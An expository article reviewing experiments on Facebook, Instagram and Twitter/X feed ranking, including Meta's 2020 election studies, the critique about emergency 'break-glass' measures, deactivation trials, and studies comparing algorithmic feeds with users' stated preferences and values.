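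Meta and the journal *Science* drew opposite conclusions from the research, and neither follows from an estimate of zero with a margin of 0.03. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the research added to findings of "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". Stroud replied that this was "not the statement we would make", according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*. *Science* put the headline "Wired to Split" on its package of papers and declined a request from Meta and the academics to add a question mark. One of the journal's staff wrote to Meta that the findings suggested Meta's algorithms were an important part of what keeps people divided. Jennifer Pan, one of the lead researchers, stayed closer to the data when she called the chronological feed "no silver bullet".

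### Emergency changes during the experiment

Around the election, Meta took temporary steps, known as break-glass measures, against false claims of voter fraud and other dangerous material. One of them, the "virality circuit breaker", slowed the spread of possibly false posts that were quickly gaining reshares. Others gave more prominence to news from sources Meta considered reliable. Platformer mentioned in July 2023 that such measures had been in force during the research, but most of the early coverage did not mention them.

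Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) turned this into a formal criticism in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, counting 63 break-glass changes to Facebook's news feed that Guess and colleagues had not reported. The control group used Facebook's algorithm as it stood during the study. If Meta had made that algorithm tougher on untrustworthy sources for a few months, the chronological feed would look worse by comparison than in an ordinary year. Readers could then conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

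Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on how often people viewed links on Facebook to check whether the changes had made a difference. They sorted more than a thousand news sources by the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets for factual accuracy, and tracked views for a year. Untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than it had been before. Ratings from a different company, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

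The timing of the fall, which begins at the election, suggests that the measures contributed, but this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The news also changed after 3 November. If false stories about the count spread widely on Facebook, the measures may have had a larger effect than the 24% indicates, because they were also offsetting an increase in such stories. If partisan sites lost some of their audience once the campaign was over, the measures had a smaller effect. An earlier study by Bandy and Diakopoulos found minimal effects from the measure that promoted credible news, although Bagchi and colleagues regard its data as consistent with theirs.

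González-Bailón and colleagues have better data on the spread of individual posts. The team, which overlaps heavily with that of Guess and colleagues and includes Meta employees, used public sources to date the first period of intense moderation to between 9 October and 10 December, about two-thirds of the experiment. Widely shared false posts averaged 770 reshares before that period, 495 during it, and 572 after Meta relaxed the measures. The number of such posts had been falling since July and was close to zero just before Election Day. By 1 December it was down by about 90%, compared with about 30% for widely shared posts of all kinds.

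Facebook was therefore an unusual place to study misinformation in late 2020, and had become so before the start date that Bagchi and colleagues use. But how much their criticism matters depends on whether the rules for ranking the feed changed, and González-Bailón and colleagues disagree with them about that. As far as González-Bailón and colleagues could tell, the rules did not change significantly during the election period, and the emergency measures worked mainly through moderation outside the ranking, such as removing posts, labelling them or limiting reshares.

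If Meta changed only the ranking, only the algorithmic group saw fewer false posts, which distorts the comparison. If Meta slowed or removed false posts across the whole platform, both groups saw fewer of them. For example, a feed that normally had 100 posts from untrustworthy sources might have had 76, and one that normally had 169 might have had 128. The chronological feed would then contain about 69% more with or without the measures, and the published percentage would also apply to ordinary times. Meta probably did both, but it has not published the information needed to work out the proportions. The academics on the team asked the company for more details of the measures and did not get them.

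### How much of the difference could disappear

Bagchi and colleagues write that a considerable part of the difference between the feeds in posts from untrustworthy sources may come from the emergency changes. They give that difference as 40.9%, while most reports gave 68.8%. Both figures describe the same result, but they use different feeds as the baseline. If the algorithmic feed has 100 posts from untrustworthy sources and the chronological feed has 168.8, the chronological feed has 68.8% more, and the algorithmic feed has about 41% fewer (100 / 168.8 ≈ 0.59).

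Neither team calculated how much of the difference would remain after a correction, so the rough estimate here is not from either paper. It takes the 24% fall at face value and assumes that the emergency changes caused all of it, applied throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. If the ordinary algorithm's share of untrustworthy posts is set at 100, the share under the experiment's algorithm would be 76, and the chronological feed's would be 76 × 1.688, or about 128. The chronological feed's share would still have been about 28% higher than that of Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

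That assumption favors the critics, because the fall they measured began on 3 November, and only 51 of the experiment's 91 days were from then on. If the algorithmic feed was at 100 for 40 days and at 76 for 51 days, it averaged about 87, which would put the chronological feed at about 146.

| Effect of the emergency changes on the algorithmic feed | Ordinary algorithm | Algorithm in the experiment | Chronological feed | Chronological compared with ordinary algorithm |
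|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 169 | 69% more |
| 24% lower from 3 November | 100 | 87 | 146 | 46% more |
| 24% lower throughout | 100 | 76 | 128 | 28% more |

The chronological feed would have matched the ordinary algorithm only if the emergency changes had cut the algorithm's share by 41% over the whole experiment and left the chronological feed unaffected. Bagchi and colleagues found a reduction a little over half that size. The direction of the original result therefore probably holds for Facebook's normal feed, but the 68.8% figure is likely too high.

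The calculation is rough because it combines two datasets that measure different things. Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to news outlets, and only links with at least 100 shares, while Guess and colleagues counted posts of every kind in participants' feeds, including photographs and plain text. The teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues relied on an outside rating of each outlet and included outlets with mixed ratings, while Guess and colleagues used sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged. The 24% is a fall in untrustworthy outlets' share of news views, whereas the 68.8% is a rise in untrustworthy sources' share of the entire feed, most of which is not news. If people saw less news of all kinds after the election, untrustworthy sources' share of the feed could fall while their share of news views stayed the same. The participants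 were also volunteers who used Facebook much more than average, and the 24% covers a period that runs eleven weeks past the end of the experiment.

The other findings are harder to correct because nobody has a comparable estimate for them. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that the emergency changes may also have affected exposure to things associated with untrustworthy sources, such as partisan news. A chronological feed might also have improved attitudes when compared with the algorithm of an ordinary year, which lacked those changes. This is possible, but the emergency changes would have had to hide an effect that does not appear in the surveys, and the chronological feed would still have shown more posts from untrustworthy sources, which could offset the benefit of fewer uncivil posts.

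### The reply and the question of independence

*Science* published the criticism together with a reply from the original researchers and an editorial by H. Holden Thorp, its editor-in-chief. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* summarizes all three. Guess and colleagues agreed that readers should not apply their results to algorithms from outside the study period. They maintained that their conclusions still stood for the comparison between the chronological feed and the algorithm Facebook was using at the time.

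They also pointed out that the 2023 paper had warned that the results might have differed "if a different content ranking system were used as an alternative". This is correct but general. A reader would take it to mean that another platform's algorithm, or a future one, might perform differently. It doesn't mention that the control feed changed partway through the experiment, or that the changes targeted something the researchers were measuring.

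Accounts differ on whether Meta should have made this clearer to its partners. Meta told Thorp that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures, and it had announced some of them publicly at the time. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor and the project's independent rapporteur, told Thorp that the researchers had not discussed the subject widely. He added that this didn't help Facebook when so many people were looking for things it had hidden. Nothing in these accounts shows that Meta adjusted the feed to influence the study, and it had an obvious reason to act against false claims about the election. Bagchi and colleagues argue only that a company could do so in future, because researchers have to register their plans in advance but platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms.

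Wagner had already assessed the project in 2023, after more than 500 hours of observation and over 350 meetings. He called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking", and found that Meta had largely kept its promises. But he concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. In his view, "independence by permission is not independent at all", since the company held the data and could limit what the academics studied.

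His more practical complaint was that outsiders can only ask for data they know about. "Researchers don't know what they don't know," he wrote, and a company has little reason to volunteer the rest. The general existence of the emergency measures, for example, was public knowledge, and the academics had the right to publish whatever they found. But to adjust for the measures, they would have needed a dated list of every change to the control feed and an account of which changes also reached the chronological one, which only the company could provide.

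Outsiders are now less able to run even the kind of check Bagchi and colleagues did. When they published, Facebook had not updated the dataset of link views since 2022 and had changed its algorithm again. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at the company, told Kelly in 2023 that the feed carried even less political content than in 2020.

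## Meta experiments that removed posts or the whole feed

People on the chronological feed in 2020 saw fewer uncivil posts but more posts from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these two changes on their attitudes may have cancelled out. Researchers in the same collaboration also ran experiments that kept Facebook's ranking but removed some or all of one kind of post. These experiments lasted three months around the election, and Meta's emergency measures affected their control groups too.

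When an experiment removes a post from a ranked feed, the post with the next-highest score moves up. Suppose the algorithm would have shown a reshared article about the election, then a cousin's wedding photo, then a post from a gardening group. Without the article, the user sees the wedding photo first and the gardening post second. The experiment therefore compares the removed post with the algorithm's next choice, while switching to a chronological feed compares all of the algorithm's choices with the most recent posts.

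### What replaced the missing posts

In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of a random group of users. R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* reports that reshares made up about a quarter of the posts in people's feeds. Princeton SPIA puts the sample at about 23,000 people, while R Street Institute gives 7,730, which may count only the group that lost its reshares.

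Without reshares, friends' posts fell by ten percentage points as a share of the feed, while posts from Groups gained eight points and those from Pages gained two. People saw less political news, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources fell by nearly a third. They also clicked and reacted less. Iyer's figures show that they spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group (64% more than the average US user, compared with 73% more for the control group). They did not move to other platforms in significant numbers.

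Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts from like-minded sources for half of 23,377 users. They used Facebook's estimate of each user's politics, which runs from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Participants above 0.5 counted as conservative and the rest as liberal. Friends counted as liberal at 0.4 or below and as conservative at 0.6 or above, and Pages and Groups were assigned the average score of their audiences. For a conservative participant, Facebook demoted everything from conservative friends, Pages and Groups, including posts unrelated to politics. The researchers chose the strongest demotion that did not leave some people's feeds almost empty.

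The table shows how many posts an average participant saw per day. The figures for moderate and opposing sources are the published shares multiplied by the totals.

| Source of posts | Control group | Like-minded posts demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 143 | 92 |
| Neither like-minded nor opposing | about 68 | about 92 |
| Opposing | about 55 | about 71 |
| All posts | 267 | 255 |

Like-minded posts fell from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%, and more of their replacements came from the political middle than from the other side. The share of uncivil posts also fell slightly, from 3.15% to 2.81%. Time on Facebook did not change significantly, evidently because the algorithm could fill the feed with other posts that kept people scrolling. The chronological feed, by contrast, had cut time on Facebook by about a fifth.

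Participants became more likely to comment on or reshare each like-minded post they still saw, by 0.13 standard deviations, and less likely to engage with each opposing post. Nyhan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that changing an algorithm cannot fully counteract people's taste for agreeable content. A simpler explanation may be that the demotion changed which posts people saw. Only the like-minded posts with the highest predicted engagement would remain in the feed after a strong demotion, and the additional opposing posts would be ones the algorithm had previously ranked too low to show. Both engagement rates would then change even if users reacted to each post as before.

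### Knowledge and political attitudes

Guess and colleagues had predicted that removing reshares would make people less polarized but also less informed about the campaign. Polarization did not change significantly. News knowledge fell among participants, although the researchers were unsure whether this would hold for all Facebook users. Reshares had brought people both reliable news and falsehoods, and both became rarer. The researchers also detected no change in trust in the media, belief in the election's legitimacy or support for political violence.

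The like-minded experiment had eight main outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims that flattered the participant's party. Seven of the estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth was an increase of 0.056 standard deviations in how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, but it was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. They also estimated 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with more extreme views or less digital skill, and none was significant after the same correction.

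The demotion cut the like-minded posts participants saw from 143 to 92 a day, but few of the lost posts were about politics. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median US user saw. Even if the figure for participants was 13.5%, the average in the chronological-feed experiment, only about seven of the 51 posts lost each day would have been political. Nyhan and colleagues deliberately included the other posts because a friend's photos can also signal which side the friend is on. But if partisan argument is what polarizes people, the demotion removed little of it, and people could still get it from television and conversation.

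For ethical reasons, the researchers also tested only a reduction in like-minded content, not an increase. Hearing their own side's case a third less often may not change the minds of people who have heard it for years, but a feed that repeated it daily might make people who have rarely heard it more partisan. Nyhan and colleagues checked whether the effect varied with how long ago participants had joined Facebook and found no sign that it did. However, a comparison among existing users cannot show what the feed does to someone who has never used one.

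### Sources that repeatedly posted falsehoods

Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, tested a narrower removal. They removed posts from Pages, Groups and websites on Facebook, and public accounts on Instagram, that had repeatedly published misinformation. They did this for half of nearly 16,000 consenting users for three months, which cut those users' exposure to the sources in their feeds by about 70%.

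Most people saw little content from untrustworthy sources to begin with. In a commentary on his university's website, Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, reports the study's figures for 231 million American Facebook accounts and 200 million Instagram accounts. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. But 23% of Facebook accounts, about 53 million, received nearly 80% of this material. The average account in that group got about 13 times as much as the average account outside it. For the most exposed 2.5%, these sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content that came from Pages and Groups.

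For each platform, the researchers compared the two groups on ten measures covering polarization, trust in the media, belief in false claims, and the ability to tell false claims from true ones. They found no measurable effect on any measure, even among people with high exposure before the experiment.

Rizoiu objects that the experiment removed few posts. Facebook users lost about three of the 250 posts they saw each day, or roughly 270 in three months, and Instagram users lost about 12 of 1,050. Removing so few posts may not change attitudes that people have held for decades. The result for highly exposed users partly answers this objection, because they lost far more than three posts a day, but the estimates for these users are less precise. If 2.5% of the participants were in the most exposed group, it would contain at most 400 people, or 200 on each side of the comparison. The margin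 of error would be about 0.2 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily miss an effect of 0.1 standard deviations in the people most likely to show one.

The removal also covered only sources that Meta's fact-checkers had flagged at least twice. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about Covid vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. The experiment provides little evidence about such unflagged posts. Meta also could not simply repeat it in the United States today, because it ended third-party fact-checking there in April 2025.

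Evidence from outside Meta also suggests that any effect on beliefs is small. Garrett (2026) tracked the online activity of two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the pandemic, in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. People chose how much to use each platform, so this is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would provide, but it does not depend on one company's data.

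Comparing the removals with the chronological switch makes cancelling effects a less likely explanation for the null results. The definitions of an untrustworthy source vary somewhat between the experiments, but the changes in exposure cover a wide range:

| Change to the Facebook feed | Share of posts from untrustworthy sources | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | Up 69% | No significant change |
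| No reshares | Down nearly a third | No significant change |
| Like-minded sources demoted | Down 28% | No significant change |
| Untrustworthy sources removed | Down about 70% | No significant change |

Removing untrustworthy posts alone did not measurably reduce hostility. It should have if those posts had made people on the chronological feed noticeably more hostile and fewer insults had made them less hostile by the same amount. Very small effects could still have cancelled out. The table does not cover other ways of choosing posts, and researchers have since changed affective polarization by reranking feeds.

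### Five weeks without Facebook

The most extreme test is to remove the feed entirely. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. In a larger experiment in 2020, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid $150 to a random 27% to stay off it for the six weeks before election day, and $25 to the others to stay off for the first of those weeks, so the groups differed for five weeks.

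Some people in the deactivation group logged in anyway and gave up the money. On a typical day, 15% to 20% of the group used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group, so the payment cut daily use by roughly 83%. Allcott and colleagues in effect divided the difference in outcomes between the groups by 0.83 to estimate the effect of staying away completely, so their estimates are somewhat larger than the intention-to-treat effects.

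The two experiments agree on knowledge of the news but differ on polarization. Negative numbers mean that people who left Facebook scored lower.

| Outcome, in standard deviations | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News knowledge | Fell by a similar amount to 2020 | −0.098 |
| Affective polarization | −0.06, not significant | −0.031, not significant |
| Issue polarization | −0.10, significant | Between −0.04 and 0.04, not significant |

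Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving Facebook mattered less in 2020 than in 2018 because a presidential campaign reaches people through many other channels. They also asked about different issues in the two years.

For affective polarization, the 2020 interval runs from −0.062 to almost exactly zero, and the effect is not significant after correction for multiple outcomes. The researchers call it small relative to the long-term growth in polarization, which they put at 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. But an effect of 0.031 would reverse about a year and a half of that growth in five weeks, which would be substantial. The experiment was too small to determine whether the effect is real.

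People who left Facebook were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap Michigan's governor, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They were also less likely to believe three false statements, including one that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. Across all the questions about misinformation, their score improved by 0.042 standard deviations, which was not significant after correction. This is weak evidence of an effect that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues did not find when they removed repeat offenders. The difference could be chance, or it could come from false claims posted by friends, since ordinary users started most of the widely shared false posts on Facebook in 2020.

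Even so, deactivation cannot show whether ranking caused any of these changes, because it removes friends, Groups and advertisements along with the algorithm. Suppose the average gap on the feeling thermometer is 52 degrees with a ranked feed, 52 with a chronological one and 51 without Facebook. Leaving Facebook would then reduce polarization by a degree even though changing the order of the posts had no effect. The results also depend on what people do instead of using Facebook. Participants in the control group who let the researchers track their phones spent about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook app. Deactivation added about ten minutes a day on Instagram and other social apps, and only one minute on news apps.

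### Votes, well-being and use after the experiment

Leaving Facebook reduced political participation by 0.167 standard deviations, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. It had no significant effect on turnout, and the researchers could rule out changes larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

The estimate for vote choice attracted more attention than the evidence warrants. Allcott and colleagues scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Deactivating Facebook lowered the average by 0.026, equivalent to 13 in every 1,000 participants switching from Trump to Biden. A shift of that size could decide a close election, but the result missed the researchers' preregistered significance threshold, and Trump's favourability barely changed. Given that small change and the usual relationship between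 favourability and voting, they would have expected the vote average to fall by only about 0.008. Deactivating Instagram had no significant effect on votes.

The clearest benefit of leaving was that people said they felt better. Well-being improved in the 2018 experiment, and *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved in 2020. The improvement was 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and 0.041 for Instagram, which was not significant after correction. Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* puts these benefits at 15% to 22% of the effect of an average psychological intervention.

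*Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026), however, describes a review of existing data which found that giving up social media entirely made people feel neither better nor worse. Participants in these experiments also know they have left the platform, so those who expect a break to help may report that it did.

Their later behaviour is harder to attribute to expectations. From the end of the payments in November 2020 through the end of December, people who had left Facebook spent 23% less time on it than the control group, and those who had left Instagram spent 15% less on that platform. The 2018 participants also used Facebook less afterwards and put a lower monetary value on it. Some may have lost the habit. But if a month away lowers the value people place on a feed, the time they spent on it before is a poor measure of how much they wanted it.

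## Comparing what Twitter's algorithm picks with what users say they want

Asking users about individual posts is a more direct way to learn whether they want what a ranked feed shows them. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the top ten posts from the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter users and asked each user to rate the posts from their own feeds. The algorithm's posts were angrier and more hostile than the chronological ones. Overall, users wanted the algorithm's posts only slightly more, and they wanted its political posts less than the political posts in the chronological feed.

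Revealed preferences are what people's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preferences are what they say they want when asked. Engagement-based ranking relies mainly on revealed preferences. If people say they don't want the posts they react to, either their reactions or their answers are a poor guide to what they want.

### Rating posts one at a time

Participants installed a browser extension that copied the top of their algorithmic feed while hiding it from view. At the same time, the researchers requested the newest posts from the accounts each person followed. The survey then showed both sets in random order. On average, 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both feeds, and participants rated those only once.

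For each post, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the post made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said whether it was hostile towards the other side and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no". People could take part up to four times, and completed 1,730 surveys in total.

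The study compared each person's reactions to different posts, so differences in age or politics between groups can't distort the result. It didn't change anyone's feed, and it measured reactions just after people read a post, so it can't show how weeks on one feed affect their attitudes. The Meta experiments measured that effect, and Gauthier and colleagues later tested it on X.

The table gives effects in standard deviations, along with the percentages for political posts from Milli and colleagues' supplement. A positive effect means the outcome was higher in the algorithmic feed.

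| Outcome | Effect, all posts | Effect, political posts | Chronological, political posts | Algorithmic, political posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author seemed angry | 0.47 | 0.75 | 52% | 62% |
| Reader felt angry | 0.27 | 0.38 | 47% | 51% |
| Author was hostile to the other side | 0.24 | Not reported | 37% | 44% |
| Reader felt worse about the other side | 0.17 | Not reported | 34% | 38% |
| Reader felt better about their own side | 0.08 | Not reported | 21% | 24% |
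| Reader wanted posts like it | 0.06 | −0.18 | 60% | 56% |

These effects are in different units from the Meta experiment's limit of 0.03 standard deviations for affective polarization, so the much larger numbers here don't necessarily mean larger effects. Here a standard deviation measures how much participants' average ratings of chronological posts varied. In the original units, the effect on feelings towards the other side is about 0.04 points per post on a scale from −2 ("much worse") to 2 ("much better"), or roughly one extra answer of "worse" for every 26 posts. This figure includes non-political posts, which the researchers counted as having no effect on these feelings.

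Users rejected 13% of all posts in each feed. Among political posts, they rejected 22% of those the algorithm picked and 16% of those in the chronological feed. Users still wanted most of the political posts the algorithm picked, so the study doesn't show that people generally dislike them.

The researchers had expected the algorithm's posts to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions, including happiness. Readers' own politics might have affected the study's judgments of anger and hostility, but the researchers got similar results when the language model GPT-4 labeled the posts. The sample was 56% Democratic, compared with 43% of Twitter users in a national election survey.

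Predicted engagement may not have caused all of these differences. Posts by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the algorithmic feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. They took up roughly one in twelve of the approximately 17,300 places in the algorithmic feeds. Platformer reported during the study that Twitter had added code to boost his posts, which Musk denied. The chronological feed also favoured some accounts, those that post often. Reuters appeared there 532 times, but only 14 times in the algorithmic feeds. Some of the extra anger may therefore come from replacing news agencies with individuals, many of whom the user did not follow.

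### A third feed based on users' answers

Across all posts, readers saw anger in 18% of the chronological feed and 26% of the algorithmic one. Whether the algorithm shows too much anger or the chronological feed shows too little depends on how much users want to see, which these percentages don't measure.

Users choose the accounts in their chronological feed, but they may not want everything those accounts post, so the feed isn't necessarily closer to what they want than the algorithm's picks. Someone might follow a comedian mainly for the political rants and ignore the tour dates. An algorithm could learn this from the user's clicks, while a chronological feed would keep showing both.

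Milli and colleagues therefore built a third feed after the survey, using the answers to the last question. They gave each post 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and took the ten highest-scoring posts from the two feeds combined, breaking ties at random. The table compares this stated-preference feed and the algorithmic feed with the chronological feed, which is the baseline and so is zero in every row.

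| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithmic feed | Stated-preference feed |
|---|---|---|
| Author seemed angry | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Reader felt angry | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Author was hostile to the other side | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Reader felt worse about the other side | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Reader felt happy | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The chronological feed was much closer than the algorithmic feed to the levels of anger and hostility in the posts users said they wanted. The algorithmic feed was slightly closer on happiness, but both feeds had much less of it than those posts did. Comparing only the two feeds would have made the algorithm's higher happiness score look like a success.

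The stated-preference feed was a little angrier than the chronological one, but this doesn't mean users wanted more anger, because the algorithm had supplied about half the posts available. Ten posts picked at random from the combined pool would have scored roughly 0.24 for authors' anger, about halfway between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Selecting posts by users' answers lowered that to 0.11, and might have lowered it further with a calmer pool.

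The pool was also small, with about 18 posts per person after removing duplicates, and users said "yes" to nearly two-thirds of them. The third feed mostly left out posts that people had rejected or didn't care about. It couldn't include the posts they would have liked best, whereas Twitter's own system chose from about 1,500 candidates.

Ranking by users' answers may also have given them more posts they agreed with. In an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues report that 11% of political posts in the chronological feed came from the other side, compared with 16% in the algorithmic one. The increase came from left-leaning users, whose share of right-leaning posts rose from 8% to 16%. The stated-preference feed had fewer posts from the other side, and more from the user's own side, than either of these feeds.

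The feed based on users' stated preferences reduced hostility mainly by removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of its political posts, almost the same as the 34% in the algorithmic feed. Users may have been rejecting criticism of their own side more than hostility in general. They might also have welcomed polite posts from the other side, but the pool of available posts may have held few of them.

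Milli and colleagues tried to remedy this by taking half a point off any post that expressed hostility towards the other side. This put it below other posts that the user had given the same survey answer, but still above posts the user wanted less. Attacks on the user's opponents fell from 33% of political posts to 17%, and users' average rating of the feed did not fall. This worked because the survey had only three possible answers, so many posts were tied. If users had rated posts from 0 to 100, some might have rated hostile posts higher than calm ones, and the penalty would then have lowered the feed's average rating.

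### Trusting behaviour or answers

The stated-preference feed is an improvement only if people's answers are a better guide to their interests than their behaviour is. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, because survey answers may not predict what people do, and people may say what they think researchers want to hear. In this survey, people answered questions about anger and hostility before saying whether they wanted a post, which may have made them less willing to say "yes" to an angry one.

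Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected evidence from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Participants reported that users often answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?", and that users rarely answer below 4 on five-point scales. Platforms cannot ask about every post, so they have to predict the answers. One platform's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers.

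Data on behaviour, by contrast, are available for almost every post, and they favour ranking. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which users in Twitter's long-term chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than those with ranked feeds. Other research at Twitter found that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. Neither figure proves that people preferred ranking, since few users change any setting, and someone who follows 60 accounts may run out of new posts in a chronological feed. But it is hard to believe that millions of people would keep returning for years to a feed that gave them nothing they wanted.

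People's descriptions of their interests are also incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news topics that 698 users had listed as interests with the ones they clicked on. For 77% of them, the list included the topic they clicked on most. But the average overlap between listed topics and most-clicked topics was only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no topics in common) to 1 (identical lists). Two lists of five topics that share two would score 0.25, because two of the eight different topics appear on both lists. A feed based only on the listed interests would have missed much of what these people clicked on.

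Personalization based on behaviour can also bring people measurable economic benefits. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalized rankings brought consumers substantial gains compared with showing everyone the bestsellers first. However, the gains were uneven, and people usually choose a product to buy more deliberately than they pause on a post.

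One reason to trust what users say they want is that people also react to things they dislike. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in the university's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that people engage with some posts out of anger, and that platforms treat this as a desire for more. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people on Facebook engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them.

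*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that separated what people actually want from what they would ideally want. Someone might actually want to read a sensational political column but ideally want to read even-handed reporting. People were more likely to choose recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more. But recommendations based on their ideal preferences left them feeling that their time was better spent, and made them more willing to pay for the service and use it again. This suggests that a company could lose customers by giving people what they click on, although people only said they would return.

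Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They were chosen because they showed this gap, so the interviews cannot measure how common it is, but all but four of the 38 eligible people in the screening survey showed it. When the participants put together a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable sources and considered the result more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement. They might have chosen less reliable sources for themselves.

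Revealed preferences also depend on how long a company measures them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook test that removed some quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. A one-month test would have suggested that people wanted clickbait, but the two-year result suggests that it gradually drove them away.

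Choosing between users' behaviour and their survey answers is therefore partly a choice between kinds of behaviour, and platforms can use both sources. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already included predicted survey answers in their rankings. Reducing hostile posts does not necessarily lower engagement. When Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved such posts down in X users' feeds, likes and shares did not fall (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024).

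### Users' values and the posts X promotes

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared X's algorithm with users' general values rather than with their wishes about particular posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and security, and installed an extension that collected their For You and Following feeds.

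A language model labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers then estimated how expressing each value affected a post's chance of reaching the For You feed, using only posts from accounts the user followed. Posts from strangers therefore cannot skew the result, as they can in most comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds.

The researchers used a rank correlation to compare the order in which the algorithm favours values with the order in which the user ranks them. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

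| Correlation with users' own values | All users | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values common in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | No significant party difference | No significant party difference |
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that expressed other values. In a repeat of the study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The partisan difference is therefore more certain than the finding that the algorithm works against Republicans' values.

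A negative correlation describes the direction in which the algorithm shifts the mix of posts, so the resulting feed can still match the user's values. For example, if caring is the user's most important value and the algorithm reduces the share of posts expressing it from 33% among followed accounts to 30% in the feed, caring may still be the most common value in the feed.

The algorithm gave the largest boosts to posts about security, tradition and obeying rules, and demoted posts about caring and about protecting nature. If Republicans rank tradition and security higher than Democrats do, that difference would produce some of the partisan gap even if the algorithm treated both parties' users the same way.

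Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. The posts people liked and reposted agreed fairly well with their values (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41). For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, who may have been replying to argue. Only 6.8% of the interactions were replies, but under Twitter's 2023 weights, a 7% chance of a reply added about twice as much to a post's score as a 93% chance of a like. A few argumentative replies could therefore outweigh many likes. The algorithm would then show the user more posts to argue with, leading to more replies.

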